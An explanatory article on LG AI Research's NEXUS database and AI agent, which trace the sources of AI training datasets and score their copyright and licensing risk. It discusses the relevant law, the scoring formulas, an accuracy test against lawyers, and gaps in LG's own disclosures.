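# LG AI Research on training-data provenance, licensing and copyright compliance

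## Dataset licenses and why LG AI Research looks behind them

LG AI Research is the artificial intelligence laboratory of the South Korean conglomerate LG Group. It opened in December 2020. Since 2021 it has built the EXAONE family of AI models, many of which anyone can download. Its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) lists K-EXAONE, from January 2026, as the newest. Like every developer of such models, the laboratory has to determine whether public datasets are legally safe to train on. It has developed an AI agent that traces where a dataset's contents came from, and it publishes the agent's ratings in a public database called NEXUS.

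Hwayoung Lee, an executive at LG AI Research, told a seminar in Seoul in June 2026 that over 99% of the training data for generative models comes from open datasets, as 김 (2026) reported for the news site ZDNet Korea in *LG AI연구원 "엑사원 넥서스, 9월 상용화…AI 법적 리스크 관리"*. Many of those datasets have a license that appears to allow commercial use, but LG argues that developers often learn very little from the license. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, LG's main paper on the subject, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) reported that of 2,852 datasets that looked commercially usable by their own licenses, only 605 (21%) still did once the agent had taken their sources into account.

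### What a license label settles

A license is the set of terms on which a rights holder lets others use, change or pass on a work. Suppose a researcher crawls a few thousand web pages, has a chatbot write questions and answers about them, and posts the result on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for AI datasets. She picks the MIT license, a software license that lets people do almost anything with the material, including sell it. A developer who finds the dataset may see only "MIT". But the web pages have their own authors, and some of the sites may forbid crawling. The company behind the chatbot may also forbid customers from training competing models on its output.

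The dataset's provenance is the record of which pages and which chatbot the researcher used, and what the researcher did to the text. The pages and the chatbot are the dataset's dependencies, LG's term for anything that goes directly into building a dataset. A dependency can be another dataset, a content provider such as a newspaper, a platform, an AI model, a software tool, or a source that the creators describe too vaguely for anyone to check. Posting the file redistributes the web text inside it. Anyone who merges the file into a larger collection and posts that collection redistributes the text again, often under a license of their own choosing.

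The label "MIT" shows what terms the uploader offers. Whether the uploader had the right to offer them depends on who owns the contents, and different parts of a single file can have different owners. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the example of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose creators took paragraphs from Wikipedia and hired crowdworkers to write over 100,000 questions about them. The creators can hold copyright in the questions but not in the paragraphs, which they did not write. Mahari and colleagues observe that most dataset developers still seem to assume they are the sole owners of their datasets.

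Contracts can also restrict the use of data that its owner has licensed permissively. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* that YouTube's terms of service prohibit outsiders from crawling a video even if the filmmaker uploaded it under a permissive license.

None of this tells a developer whether the law requires permission in the first place. Sometimes it does not.

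### Fair use and text and data mining

In the United States, the main exception to copyright is fair use. A court weighs the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it transforms the original; the nature of the work; how much of it the user took; and the effect on the market for the original. In the legal framework it publishes alongside NEXUS, LG AI Research cites two appeals court decisions, *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) and *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Both held that scanning books in bulk to extract new information about them was fair use, but neither concerned generative AI.

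LG's framework treats *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, about a legal search tool trained on a competitor's case summaries, as undecided. A Delaware court rejected Ross's fair use defense in February 2025. That June, two federal judges in California ruled at least partly for AI developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training a language model on books was fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta largely because the authors had shown too little harm to their market. These are trial court rulings, which do not bind other courts.

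The European Union has copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, rather than a fair use doctrine. Article 3 of its 2019 copyright directive covers scientific research. Article 4 also covers commercial developers if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not reserved the right. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations and to publish a summary of their training content. A European developer may therefore need to know which web page a text came from even when it doesn't need a license to use it.

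Article 35-5 of Korea's Copyright Act is a general exception for uses that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its author's interests. Korean law also protects database producers, even when the individual entries lack creativity. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is a general AI law, not a copyright exception. LG AI Research wrote in its February 2026 report that fair use decisions can differ by country and even by court, and said it built the agent because of this uncertainty.

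Mahari and colleagues argue that fair use fits scraped text better than purpose-built training data. News articles aren't written to train language models, so training puts them to a new purpose. Questions and answers written for training have no other purpose, so copying them for training looks much more like ordinary copying. If they are right, a court in the MIT example might excuse the use of the crawled pages more readily than a breach of the terms on the researcher's own annotations. The restrictions LG finds by looking behind a dataset's license could therefore be weaker than those in the license itself.

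LG's framework leaves open that fair use or a text-and-data-mining exception may apply when it is unclear whether data has a license. It gives the worst grade to data whose terms explicitly forbid use, especially for AI training. The grades are estimates of how likely a dispute is, so a bad grade does not mean that a court has found, or would find, infringement.

### The audits that came before

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective of researchers and legal experts, distrusted dataset license labels before LG did. It published its first audit in 2023, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2024 as Longpre, Mahari and Chen (2024), *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*. The audit covered 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, which developers use to teach a trained model to follow instructions.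 For each dataset, the auditors gathered every license reported on GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code and elsewhere. Annotators then looked for a license that the creators had attached to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. They sorted the results by permitted use: commercial, non-commercial, academic only, or unspecified. If a dataset had several licenses, they applied the strictest.

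The three hosting and index sites listed no license for 69% to 72% of the datasets. Searching by hand cut that to about 30%. Mahari and colleagues also report that 66% of the Hugging Face licenses they analyzed fell in a different use category from the one the author intended, often a more permissive one.

The 66% mostly reflects missing license labels rather than false ones. In the audit's own table, Hugging Face's category disagreed with the annotators' for 1,203 of the 1,858 datasets (65%), and in 894 of those cases the site had no license on record where the annotators found one. The authors class 27% of the Hugging Face entries as too permissive, but that figure also includes blanks. On the site, 122 datasets (just under 7%) were labeled "commercial" although their creators had limited them to non-commercial or academic use. A developer who trains on hundreds of datasets at once could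 still run into many of these. The authors explain that contributors often mistook the license on a repository's code for a license on its data.

This first audit mainly compared each dataset's license label with the license its creator had chosen. It recorded where the text came from but mostly did not check the creator's choice against the terms of those sources. To make that check, the Initiative ran a later audit, published in December 2024, in which Longpre and colleagues traced 3,916 text, speech and video datasets back to their origins by hand and noted the strictest terms among each dataset's sources. Only 25% of the text datasets had non-commercial licenses, but datasets with at least one restricted source held 99.8% of the text, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

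The 99.8% figure overstates how much of the text is itself restricted, because one restricted source is enough to mark a whole dataset and a few huge datasets dominate any total by tokens. Counted by dataset, 45% of the text datasets combined a commercial license with a restricted source, compared with 7% of the speech datasets. The size of the mismatch between licenses and sources therefore depends heavily on the kind of data and the counting method.

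LG built directly on the first audit. Of the 3,612 datasets that Kim and colleagues set out to rate, 612 came from the Initiative's collection and the rest from Hugging Face's list of most-downloaded datasets. There is little other sign of a connection. LG's paper shares no authors with either audit, and the Initiative names a Mozilla fund as its supporter. LG's paper cites the 2023 audit but not the December 2024 one, although the later study is much closer to LG's work. LG wanted to add automation and a separate rating for every item in the chain between a dataset and its origins.

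### LG's argument, premise by premise

Kim and colleagues start from the empirical premise that a dataset's license label does not show the restrictions on its sources. This is the best supported of their premises, since the Initiative had already reached much the same finding by a different method.

LG AI Research then holds that a dataset inherits the risk of its sources, so it should never be rated safer than any of them. This is a legal premise, and LG AI Research asserts it more than defends it. It seems right for copied text, because someone who reposts an article under the MIT license cannot grant rights she never had. The premise is weaker for other material. US copyright does not protect individual facts, as LG AI Research explains, so a table of dates and prices taken from news stories may inherit no risk from the stories' copyright.

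Chatbot output is harder still. OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to develop competing models, but they are a contract with OpenAI's customers, so someone who downloads a dataset that a customer made has not agreed to them. Robert Mahari, one of the auditors, and his colleagues counted the terms as a non-commercial license for simplicity and noted that their force against third parties is in dispute. Mahari said in MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* that dataset licenses "ought to matter, and they should be enforceable", which is a view about what the law should do. LG's rule for rating risk treats the restriction as though it follows the data.

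LG also argues that the chains of dependencies between datasets are too long and tangled for lawyers to trace by hand. One dataset sat at the top of a chain 16 steps deep, and another mixed more than 1,600 original sources, but these cases are not typical. The agent found no dependencies for 42% of the 3,612 target datasets, in some cases probably because nobody had documented how the dataset was made. Among the others, the median chain was two steps deep, and three quarters went no deeper than three. The burden of tracing seems to come more from the number of branches than from their length.

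The Initiative had also just traced 3,916 datasets by hand, slightly more than LG's own list of targets. LG did go further in one respect, following its targets to another 13,817 sources and tools and trying to find the terms of each. Even so, the paper overstates the difficulty when it calls the work "beyond human capabilities", though the work is plausibly slow and expensive for people.

Kim and colleagues conclude from these premises that AI agents must do the tracing. This conclusion also depends on an agent being able to find sources and license terms at least as reliably as a lawyer. LG tested this and reports that its agent did better. Courts and legislatures decide whether risk passes down the chain, so no such test can show whether it does. LG is also more cautious in practice than in its argument, since licensed attorneys check the agent's findings as well, according to LG AI Research's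 *About NEXUS*.

### From 2023 to March 2025

LG began working on the problem well before it published anything. According to 김, its cooperation with Yulchon, a Korean law firm, began three years before June 2026, or in about 2023, the year of the Initiative's first audit. LG opened NEXUS to the public on February 17, 2025, with the announcement *Unveiling NEXUS* (Sohn, Jo and colleagues, 2025). It published the paper in March, calling the agent AutoCompliance, and later used the name EXAONE Nexus for both the agent and the product.

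## How the legal risk of a dataset is scored

LG AI Research rates datasets by 18 legal criteria, which it calls the Data Compliance framework. For each criterion, the agent gives a dataset or one of its sources a score from 1 (highest risk) to 5 (lowest). A formula then turns the scores into one of seven risk classes. LG AI Research's *Data Compliance* sets out the criteria and the legal reasoning behind them, and Kim and colleagues give the formulas.

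### The criteria and their weights

The criteria fall into four groups. License terms carry 36% of the weight, personal data and security 22%, and the period and territory of use 19%. The remaining 23% covers other risks, such as the collection method and any lawsuits over the data. Some low scores also cap the dataset's class, regardless of its other scores.

| Criterion | Weight | Scores that cap the class |
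|---|---|---|
| 1.1 License to use the data | none | Limits the class directly |
| 1.2 Right to modify the data | 10% | |
| 1.3 Disputes over a model's outputs | 15% | 1: B-1 at best |
| 1.4 Rights to the outputs | 8% | 1: B-1 at best |
| 1.5 Duty to give notice of use | 3% | |
| 2.1 Period of use | 7% | 1: C-2 |
| 2.2 Whether the owner can revoke the license | 3% | |
| 2.3 Limits on how long a model can stay in service | 5% | |
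| 2.4 Territory of use | 4% | |
| 3.1 Personal data | 9% | 1 or 2: C-2 |
| 3.2 Consent of the people concerned | 3% | 1: C-2 |
| 3.3 Pseudonymized data | 3% | 1: C-1 at best |
| 3.4 Passing personal data to third parties | 5% | 1: B-1 at best, if a third party will process the data |
| 3.5 Limits on who may use the data | 2% | |
| 4.1 Collection method | 8% | |
| 4.2 Known disputes over the same data | 10% | |
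| 4.3 Other contract risks | 5% | |
| 4.4 Type of license terms | none | |

The scoring gives the most weight to the chance that a trained model's output will lead to a dispute. Data scores 5 if the author has consented, or if the model generates nothing that could resemble the original, as with a classifier that only decides whether a photo shows a dog. It scores 4 if people would struggle to recognize it in an output, as with audio or molecular structures, and 1 if close copies are likely. LG AI Research bases this on American lawsuits such as *Doe v. GitHub* and *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, in which plaintiffs lost claims partly because they could not show current output that copied their own work. The criterion therefore measures how visible the use of the data would be, which affects the odds of a lawsuit more than the legality of the training.

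The right to modify matters because developers usually clean and reformat text before training, and a court might treat that as altering the work. Full permission scores 5, unknown terms score 2 and a complete ban scores 1. Kim and colleagues describe the right to modify as the most heavily weighted criterion, but their table gives more weight to output disputes.

The score for known disputes falls to 3 if someone has claimed more than 1 billion won over the same data, and to 1 if the claim exceeds 10 billion won (roughly $7 million). The collection method scores 3 for ordinary web crawling, and 1 if the collector ignored a site's robots.txt, the file listing pages that crawlers should not visit, or took the data from a pirate library.

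LG treats missing information inconsistently. A dataset scores 2 if its collection method is unknown, which is worse than the score for ordinary crawling. But it scores 4 if nobody knows whether it contains personal data, while a dataset that very probably does contain some scores 2 and is automatically rated C-2. A dataset whose creator admits that it probably includes people's names and addresses can therefore get a far worse rating than one whose creator says nothing.

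Some scores also depend on what the user plans to do with the data. Data full of personal details scores 5 if the company plans to anonymize it, and the same photos carry less output risk when used to train a classifier than an image generator. People who rate datasets for a public database can't know each visitor's plans, so they have to make assumptions about them.

For two minor criteria, LG AI Research's separate *Data Compliance* document is a better guide than the paper. In the paper's appendix, the entry on the duty to give notice (1.5) appears to repeat the text on rights to outputs, and the entry on territory (2.4) describes limits on a model's service period. In the separate document, the score for notice is 5 if a company can give it, 4 if it can't but has no duty to, and 2 if it can't despite having a duty to. The score for territory is 5 if the company can use the data worldwide,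 4 if the territorial limits are unknown, 2 if the license covers only certain regions that include Korea, the US and the EU, and 1 if it covers only regions that don't include them.

Sohn and colleagues wrote that LG based the weights on real disputes and case law. *Data Compliance* discusses many cases, but it doesn't show how LG used them to arrive at a weight of 15% for one criterion and 10% for another. LG calls the standards "preliminary" and "neither absolute nor final", and recommends using them as flexible guidelines that can be adjusted for the country and the kind of AI service.

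### The seven classes

Each class except the lowest has a minimum score. Kim and colleagues report that LG drew up the classes after evaluating more than 1,000 datasets.

| Class | Minimum score | Risk as LG describes it |
|---|---|---|
| A-1 | 4.90 | Virtually no risk of a dispute |
| A-2 | 4.57 | Low likelihood of a violation, no known legal cases |
| A-3 | 4.22 | Some likelihood of a violation, no known legal cases |
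| B-1 | 3.73 | High likelihood of a violation, a few known cases |
| B-2 | 3.51 | High likelihood of a violation, some known cases |
| C-1 | 3.18 | Substantially high likelihood, a sizeable number of cases |
| C-2 | none | Substantially high likelihood, cases with large sums at stake |

LG generally treats class A as commercially usable, B as fit for internal research and C as unusable for any purpose, including training.

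LG AI Research does not assign a weight to the existence of a license, because it directly limits which risk classes a dataset can receive. Data can reach A-1 if it is in the public domain or its owner allows unrestricted commercial use. Data that the owner has licensed only for purposes such as internal research falls between A-2 and B-2. If nobody knows whether a license exists, the range is B-1 to C-1, and data whose terms explicitly forbid the use gets C-2.

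The range for research-only data, A-2 to B-2, is hard to reconcile with the meaning of class A. A dataset that its owner has restricted to research could be rated A-2, which is supposed to be commercially usable. Sohn and colleagues add to the confusion by describing everything in this range as free for research but with some restrictions on commercial use. Kim and colleagues repeat the range in their text, but their table of caps appears to allow research-only data no rating above B-2. Class A reliably means "commercially usable" only under that stricter cap.

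### From one dataset to its whole family tree

LG calls any single item under review an entity, whether it is a dataset, a website or an AI model. An entity's individual score is the weighted sum of its own scores:

S(e) = Σᵢ wᵢ × sᵢ(e)

Here sᵢ(e) is the score of entity e on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The score and any caps determine the individual class.

The aggregate score covers the license dependency graph, which maps a dataset, its dependencies, their dependencies and so on. For each criterion, LG takes the lowest score anywhere in the graph and then adds up the results with the same weights:

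A(e) = Σᵢ wᵢ × min sᵢ(v), with the minimum taken over every entity v in the graph of e, including e itself

Applying the caps to these lowest scores then gives the aggregate class. Kim and colleagues score platforms, AI models and software only on the existence of a license and on output disputes, so a translation tool, for example, can't lower a dataset's score for personal data.

In an invented example, a question-and-answer dataset scores 5 on everything except output disputes, where it scores 3. The two lost points lower its individual score by 2 × 0.15 = 0.30, to 4.70, which puts it in class A-2.

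The text in this dataset comes from a website that allows commercial use but doesn't mention modification, so the site scores 2 on modification. It scores 2 on output disputes because a model could reproduce parts of its articles, 3 on rights to that output because they are unclear, and 3 on collection because the text came from a crawler. It scores 1 on known disputes because its owner has sued an AI company for more than 10 billion won. It scores 5 on every other criterion.

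The site has the lowest score on all five of these criteria. From a perfect 5, the dataset loses 0.30 for modification, 0.45 for output disputes, 0.16 for output rights, 0.16 for collection and 0.40 for known disputes. The total deduction of 1.47 leaves an aggregate score of 3.53, which puts the dataset in class B-2. A company that read only the dataset's own terms would have thought it safe for a commercial product, but with the source included LG would limit it to internal research. If the site's terms forbade AI training, the class would be C-2 regardless of the score.

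The dataset in the example only just qualifies for B-2, which requires a score of 3.51. Losing one more point on a criterion with a 3% weight would lower its score to 3.50 and its class to C-1, which LG considers unusable. It would lose that point if its license didn't state whether the owner can revoke it. If the website very probably contained personal data, as many crawled sites do, the cap would put the dataset in C-2.

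### UltraFeedback and the missing 11%

Kim and colleagues use UltraFeedback as an example. It is a dataset of chatbot answers graded by OpenAI's GPT-4, and developers use it to teach other models which answers to prefer. It has an MIT license and scores 4.51 on its own, which puts it in class A-3. Its sources include GPT-4 and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. UltraFeedback falls four classes, to C-2, when its sources are counted.

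The paper's analysis uses only 14 of the 18 criteria, leaving out consent, pseudonymized data, the transfer of personal data to third parties and the type of license terms. The remaining weights add up to 89%, so on a plain reading, a perfect dataset would score 5 × 0.89 = 4.45. A score of 4.51 would then be impossible, and no entity could reach A-2, let alone A-1. Yet by individual class, the paper counts 1,651 entities in A-2 and 135 in A-1.

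LG must therefore either scale up the remaining weights to total 100% or give the missing criteria a default score. The paper doesn't state which, and the choice can change a rating. If every missing criterion counts as a 5, the invented dataset keeps its aggregate score of 3.53. If LG rescales the weights instead, the loss of 1.47 grows to 1.47 ÷ 0.89 = 1.65, the score drops to 3.35 and the class changes from B-2 to C-1.

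This makes it hard for outsiders to check ratings near a boundary. LG AI Research calls the database's formula "proprietary" on its page about NEXUS, so it is also unclear whether current ratings follow the published version exactly. This uncertainty doesn't affect UltraFeedback's C-2 rating, because that class has no minimum score.

### What the lowest score leaves out

LG AI Research argues for looking at the worst source because a combined dataset may have to meet the strictest terms attached to any of its parts. That is reasonable for someone who wants to repost the whole dataset, but less helpful to a developer who could remove the part with those terms.

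The aggregate class doesn't depend on how much of the data came from each source. Suppose a dataset has a million documents, and ten of them came from a site that forbids AI training. The whole dataset would get C-2, the same class as a dataset taken entirely from that site. A developer could delete the ten documents from the first dataset and use the rest, but would have nothing left after doing the same to the second. LG's own document recommends similar filtering for personal data, advising companies to remove what they can't lawfully use and train on the rest.

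Taking the minimum can also combine the worst features of unrelated sources. If one source bans modification and another is in a lawsuit, the dataset gets both low scores, even if no single document has both problems. Adding a source to the graph can lower the dataset's class but never raise it. A creator who lists twenty sources is therefore more exposed to a downgrade than one who lists none, whose dataset keeps its individual class.

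The rule is too lenient when licenses conflict. Two licenses can each be acceptable alone but impossible to obey together. LG AI Research gives the example of the software licenses GPLv2 and Apache 2.0. GPLv2 requires a combined work to carry GPLv2's terms with no added restrictions, but Apache 2.0 contains conflicting terms, for instance on patents. Each source could still score well on every weighted criterion, so the minimum score would also be high. LG records the type of license terms under criterion 4.4, and Kim and colleagues use it for a separate analysis of redistribution, but this criterion has no weight and no cap. A dataset that nobody can lawfully redistribute could therefore still get a good class.

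### Whether a chatbot's terms bind a downloader

When the source is an AI model, the lowest-score rule also raises the disputed question of whether OpenAI's ban on training competing models binds people who only download a dataset. Peter Henderson, who teaches computer science and public affairs at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, who teaches law at Stanford, examine this question under US law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024).

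They side with the downloader, since "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Courts have sometimes enforced software restrictions against later users, but in those cases the terms were attached to the software itself. OpenAI claims no ownership of its models' output and attaches no such terms to it. The output probably has no copyright either, so the company has little to license. A competitor that finds the output online can therefore probably train on it, as long as it didn't get the output directly from OpenAI.

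The customer who made the dataset is in a weaker position. Henderson and Lemley accept that OpenAI might have a claim against the customer for breaking the terms or helping someone else get around them. They doubt the claim would succeed in many likely cases, partly because AI companies generally allow customers to share output.

Even a claim against a direct customer could fail, because federal copyright law can override a contract that amounts to private control over copying. Henderson and Lemley expect the federal appeals court in New York to rule this way, while courts that follow an older decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, might enforce the terms. LG AI Research cites *Doe v. GitHub* for the view that a claim for breaching terms by training on code can survive this challenge. The case law is therefore unsettled for customers, but the argument for override is stronger for people who only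 download a dataset.

LG's formula treats a ban in a copyright license and a ban in a chatbot's terms of use the same way. Both lead to C-2, and both pass to every dataset further down the chain. Passing on a copyright restriction makes sense because it can bind people who never agreed to it. For contract terms, LG would need to know whether the developer is a customer or has only downloaded the file. UltraFeedback might stay in C-2 anyway, because Common Crawl probably contains personal data, which would be enough to put it there.

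LG's description of C-2 refers to cases that have already reached litigation or regulators with large sums at stake. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no model developer had sought damages or an injunction under terms like OpenAI's, and the only enforcement they knew of was suspending some accounts. On that record, downloaded GPT-4 output fit LG's description of A-3 better than its description of C-2. LG could reply that it is rating the chance of a dispute, and that a company competing with OpenAI has good reason to avoid becoming the test case, but its description of C-2 refers to disputes already under way.

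## How the agent traces sources and how LG uses it

LG's dataset ratings depend on how well its agent searches, because a source the agent never finds can't lower a dataset's class. Kim and colleagues built the agent from three modules. A navigation module looks for relevant web pages, a question-answering module extracts information from them, and a scoring module rates the legal risk.

### One run, from web address to rating

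The user gives the agent a single web address, such as UltraFeedback's page on Hugging Face. The question-answering module reads the page and extracts the dataset's name, its type and some metadata, such as its languages. The navigation module then uses the name and type to look for license documents, research papers and other pages about the dataset. The question-answering module searches these for the license terms and the name and web address of everything that went directly into the dataset. The scoring module uses the license terms, type and metadata to score the dataset on LG's criteria.

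UltraFeedback's dependencies include GPT-4 and two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and ShareGPT. The agent starts a new search for each of them, then for each of theirs, and works out the aggregate class once it finds no more dependencies. It stores its results, so it can examine Common Crawl once and reuse the rating for every later dataset that contains it. This saves a lot of time, but a mistake about Common Crawl would affect all those datasets.

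In LG's 2025 survey, the agent found license terms for only 8,072 of 17,429 entities. Kim and colleagues investigated the missing terms by hand and attributed most of the gap to license information that isn't on the web.

LG made the modules by fine-tuning EXAONE 3.5 32B, a language model it released in December 2024. According to Sohn and colleagues, LG trained the navigation and question-answering modules on synthetic (machine-generated) examples and the scoring module on examples that lawyers had labeled. LG keeps the training data private.

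By June 2026 LG was describing the system differently. 김 reported that it had three agents: one finds data and license documents, another rates them on the 18 criteria, and a third checks the results. The first seems to do the work of both the navigation and question-answering modules, so the checker would be the new part. 김 doesn't explain how the checker works or how many errors it catches. If it runs on the same model as the other two, it may miss the same kinds of errors they do.

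### The accuracy test

To test the agent, Kim and colleagues took the 1,000 most-downloaded datasets on Hugging Face as of June 2024 and picked 216 at random. They measured how well the agent found each dataset's dependencies and license terms, and compared it with lawyers and two chatbots that could search the web. The measure was set accuracy, also called the Jaccard index:

Set accuracy = (items in both the answer and the key) ÷ (items in either)

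Suppose the answer key lists four dependencies, and the agent names three of them plus one that isn't in the key. The two lists share three items and contain five different items in total, so the set accuracy is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

| | Dependencies | License terms | Time per dataset | Cost per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG's agent | 81.04% | 95.83% | 53.1 seconds | $0.29 |
| Lawyers | 64.19% | 87.73% | 2,418 seconds | $207 |
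| ChatGPT-4o | 25.00% | 39.81% | – | – |
| Perplexity Pro | 28.24% | 22.22% | – | – |

Five lawyers, each with at least 20 hours of training in similar tasks, divided the datasets among themselves and took about 40 minutes per dataset. The agent took 53.1 seconds, which is about 45 times as fast, and cost about a 700th as much. Its cost is estimated as the rent for a cloud server over that time, at $14,225 a month. The estimate assumes that the server is never idle and leaves out the cost of developing the agent.

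The chatbots were the versions available on September 30, 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. In its accounts from 2026, LG repeats the comparison with lawyers but doesn't compare the agent with newer chatbots.

Even for 2024, the comparison with the chatbots may be unfair. Their dependency scores correspond almost exactly to whole numbers of datasets (54 out of 216 for ChatGPT-4o and 61 out of 216 for Perplexity Pro), while the agent's and the lawyers' do not. Set accuracy gives partial credit, so the total over 216 datasets would rarely be a whole number, and it is even less likely that this would happen for both chatbots. One possible explanation is that the chatbots got credit only for a perfect list, which would exaggerate the agent's lead over them but not affect its comparison with the lawyers.

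### What the test leaves out

The test measured whether the agent found the right sources and documents, not whether it gave the right risk class, which is what users of the ratings care about. Sohn and colleagues credit the agent's results partly to the algorithms in its scoring module, but neither accuracy figure covers scoring.

Five legal experts, with at least 31 hours of training, wrote the answer key. They looked for the dependencies and license terms of all 216 datasets, then pooled their answers and agreed on a final list. This is probably more reliable than one lawyer working alone, but if all five overlooked a real source and the agent found it, the agent lost points for a correct answer. The key also reflects LG's conventions about what counts as a dependency, for instance when a creator mentions only "web data". LG trained the agent for this task, and a lawyer with 20 hours of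 practice may not have learned every convention.

Kim and colleagues misread their own measure when they write that human experts overlook more than 35% of critical dependencies and the agent fewer than 19%. These figures are 100% minus the set accuracies, but extra items lower set accuracy too. In the example above, subtraction would give a miss rate of 40%, although the agent missed only one source in four. Subtraction therefore gives an upper limit on the average share missed. That limit supports the claim about the agent but not the one about the lawyers, who may have missed far fewer than 35% and listed some extra sources.

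The test also appears to cover only a dataset's direct dependencies, whereas the aggregate class depends on the whole graph. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors can propagate through the graph. An agent that found 90% of the sources at each step would find only about 73% of the sources three steps down. Popular datasets probably have better documentation than the obscure sources further along the chain, so the agent may do worse on those sources than it did in the test.

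Under LG's lowest-score rule, one mistaken link to a source in class C-2 can make a dataset unusable. The formula treats doubtful links the same as certain ones, and Kim and colleagues suggest that a future version could account for uncertainty.

In November 2026, LG announced that the agent was 26% more accurate than legal experts, as 황 (2026) reported in *LG AI연구원, AI 학습 데이터 저작권 분석 기술로 국가지식재산위원장상*. This may not be a new result, since 81.04 is 26% higher than 64.19. LG also repeated its claim that the agent is 45 times as fast, but changed the cost comparison from about 1/700 of the lawyers' cost to about 1/1,000.

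### How much the lawyers check

In its February 2026 report, LG AI Research describes the agent's work as a first pass and leaves final judgment and responsibility to human lawyers. On its NEXUS page, the company promises that licensed attorneys check all of the agent's findings but doesn't guarantee that the ratings are accurate. According to 황, LG worked with about 40 lawyers from large Korean and foreign firms to verify that the results were legally sound.

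It is hard to tell how thorough these checks are. By November 2026 LG had published ratings for more than 20,000 datasets, or about 500 for each of the 40 lawyers if they shared the work equally. Each lawyer would need about 336 hours to review 500 datasets from scratch at the speed of the lawyers in the test, or about 42 hours to spend five minutes on each dataset.

The lawyers in the test cost about $308 an hour, so even a five-minute check by one of them would cost about $26, nearly 90 times as much as the agent's run. The agent and the check together would still cost only an eighth as much as a full human review. LG's claim of a 700-fold saving therefore applies to the agent alone, not to the process LG recommends.

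Neither the February report nor the news coverage gives a figure for how often the lawyers overrule the agent's risk class, which would be the most useful number to have.

### The rules for LG's own models

The agent's check is now mandatory for every AI model LG AI Research develops, according to 황, and LG uses it at each stage from data collection to deployment. 김 reported in June 2026 that class C data may not be used for training. LG also grades its finished models A, B or C, because a lawsuit or a change in regulation can make a model riskier after training.

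LG also introduced a broader review in 2024, the AI Ethical Impact Assessment. Project teams identify possible harms, agree on remedies and assign someone to carry them out, and LG checks at the end whether the remedies were carried out. In 2025 the assessments covered about 60 projects and identified 219 risks. Copyright compliance for training data made up 13% of these, or about 28 cases. Unrepresentative data was the most common problem, at 19%.

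For copyright, the teams' remedy was to review individual datasets for compliance. LG reports that projects carried out 82% of all planned remedies and about 85% of those for data problems. It attributes most of the rest to postponed projects and work that carried over into later phases. LG doesn't give a separate rate for copyright, so some of the 28 copyright cases may still have been open when the projects ended.

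### What happens to class B data

Hwayoung Lee claimed that over 99% of generative models' training data comes from open datasets, and said at the same seminar that data developers make themselves or license often comes to only 1% or 2%. LG, however, found that only 21% of apparently commercial datasets are usable. These figures can't be combined to estimate how much usable data exists, because Lee was describing shares of training data, while LG's survey counted every dataset equally, regardless of size. But if Lee and LG are both roughly right, a company that wants to train a large commercial model on class A data alone has to give up most of the usual supply.

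Of the 5,534 entities in LG's survey that had dependencies, the agent put 360 in class A, 1,214 in class B and 3,960 in class C. Allowing class B as well as class A would more than quadruple the number available, from 360 to 1,574.

LG's accounts of what it does with this data don't quite agree. In June 2026, 김 reported that LG excludes class C data and "manages" class B data, the class that might lead to a dispute. The February report implies a stricter rule. It describes the roughly 80% of datasets that failed the commercial test as hidden risks, and says that filtering them out made LG's models legally safer. The coverage of K-EXAONE's launch also suggests a strict rule. According to Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally*, LG evaluates all of the training data and excludes anything with potential copyright issues, which would seem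 to include class B data.

This matters more now that LG's models are open to business users. LG released EXAONE 3.5 for research and asked companies to get in touch about commercial use. In July 2026 it released K-EXAONE 2.0, a 750-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use (권 and 서, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*). If "managing" class B data includes training on it, LG has to explain why data it rates as fit for internal research can go into a model that anyone may use commercially.

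### What LG discloses about its training data

The technical reports for LG's models don't answer the question. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) has a three-sentence section on data compliance. The section lists some legal risks, states that LG conducts compliance reviews throughout development, and refers readers to LG's ethics principles and to the report on EXAONE 3.0, a model from August 2024. It doesn't mention the agent or the risk classes. LG used the same three sentences in *EXAONE 3.5* (2024), before it announced NEXUS.

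LG pre-trained K-EXAONE on 11 trillion tokens of data, which it describes only in general terms, such as web text and synthetic text. For fine-tuning, LG also used data from the Korea Data Industry Promotion Agency, a public institution. The account of the training doesn't name any public datasets, so outsiders can't look up the training data in NEXUS and see how LG rated it.

The EXAONE 3.5 report mentions a "massively web-crawled corpus" and preference data that LG made by collecting answers from "multiple models", which it doesn't name. UltraFeedback is in class C-2 because of sources of the same two kinds, Common Crawl and GPT-4. LG may have used safer sources, for example by removing personal data from its web text or collecting answers only from models whose terms allow it. Without the sources' names, a reader can't tell whether EXAONE 3.5, the model underneath the agent, would pass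 the agent's own check.

K-EXAONE's section on data compliance also doesn't mention the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires. Lee told the seminar that disclosure of training data would become mandatory, and that this would increase demand for services like LG's. Publishing a list of K-EXAONE's datasets with their NEXUS ratings would be a good way for LG to advertise its service.

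### The public database and the paid service

For each dataset, NEXUS lists the sources, the depth of the graph, the license and the risk class. Someone who disagrees with LG's scoring can still use the list of sources to see what to check.

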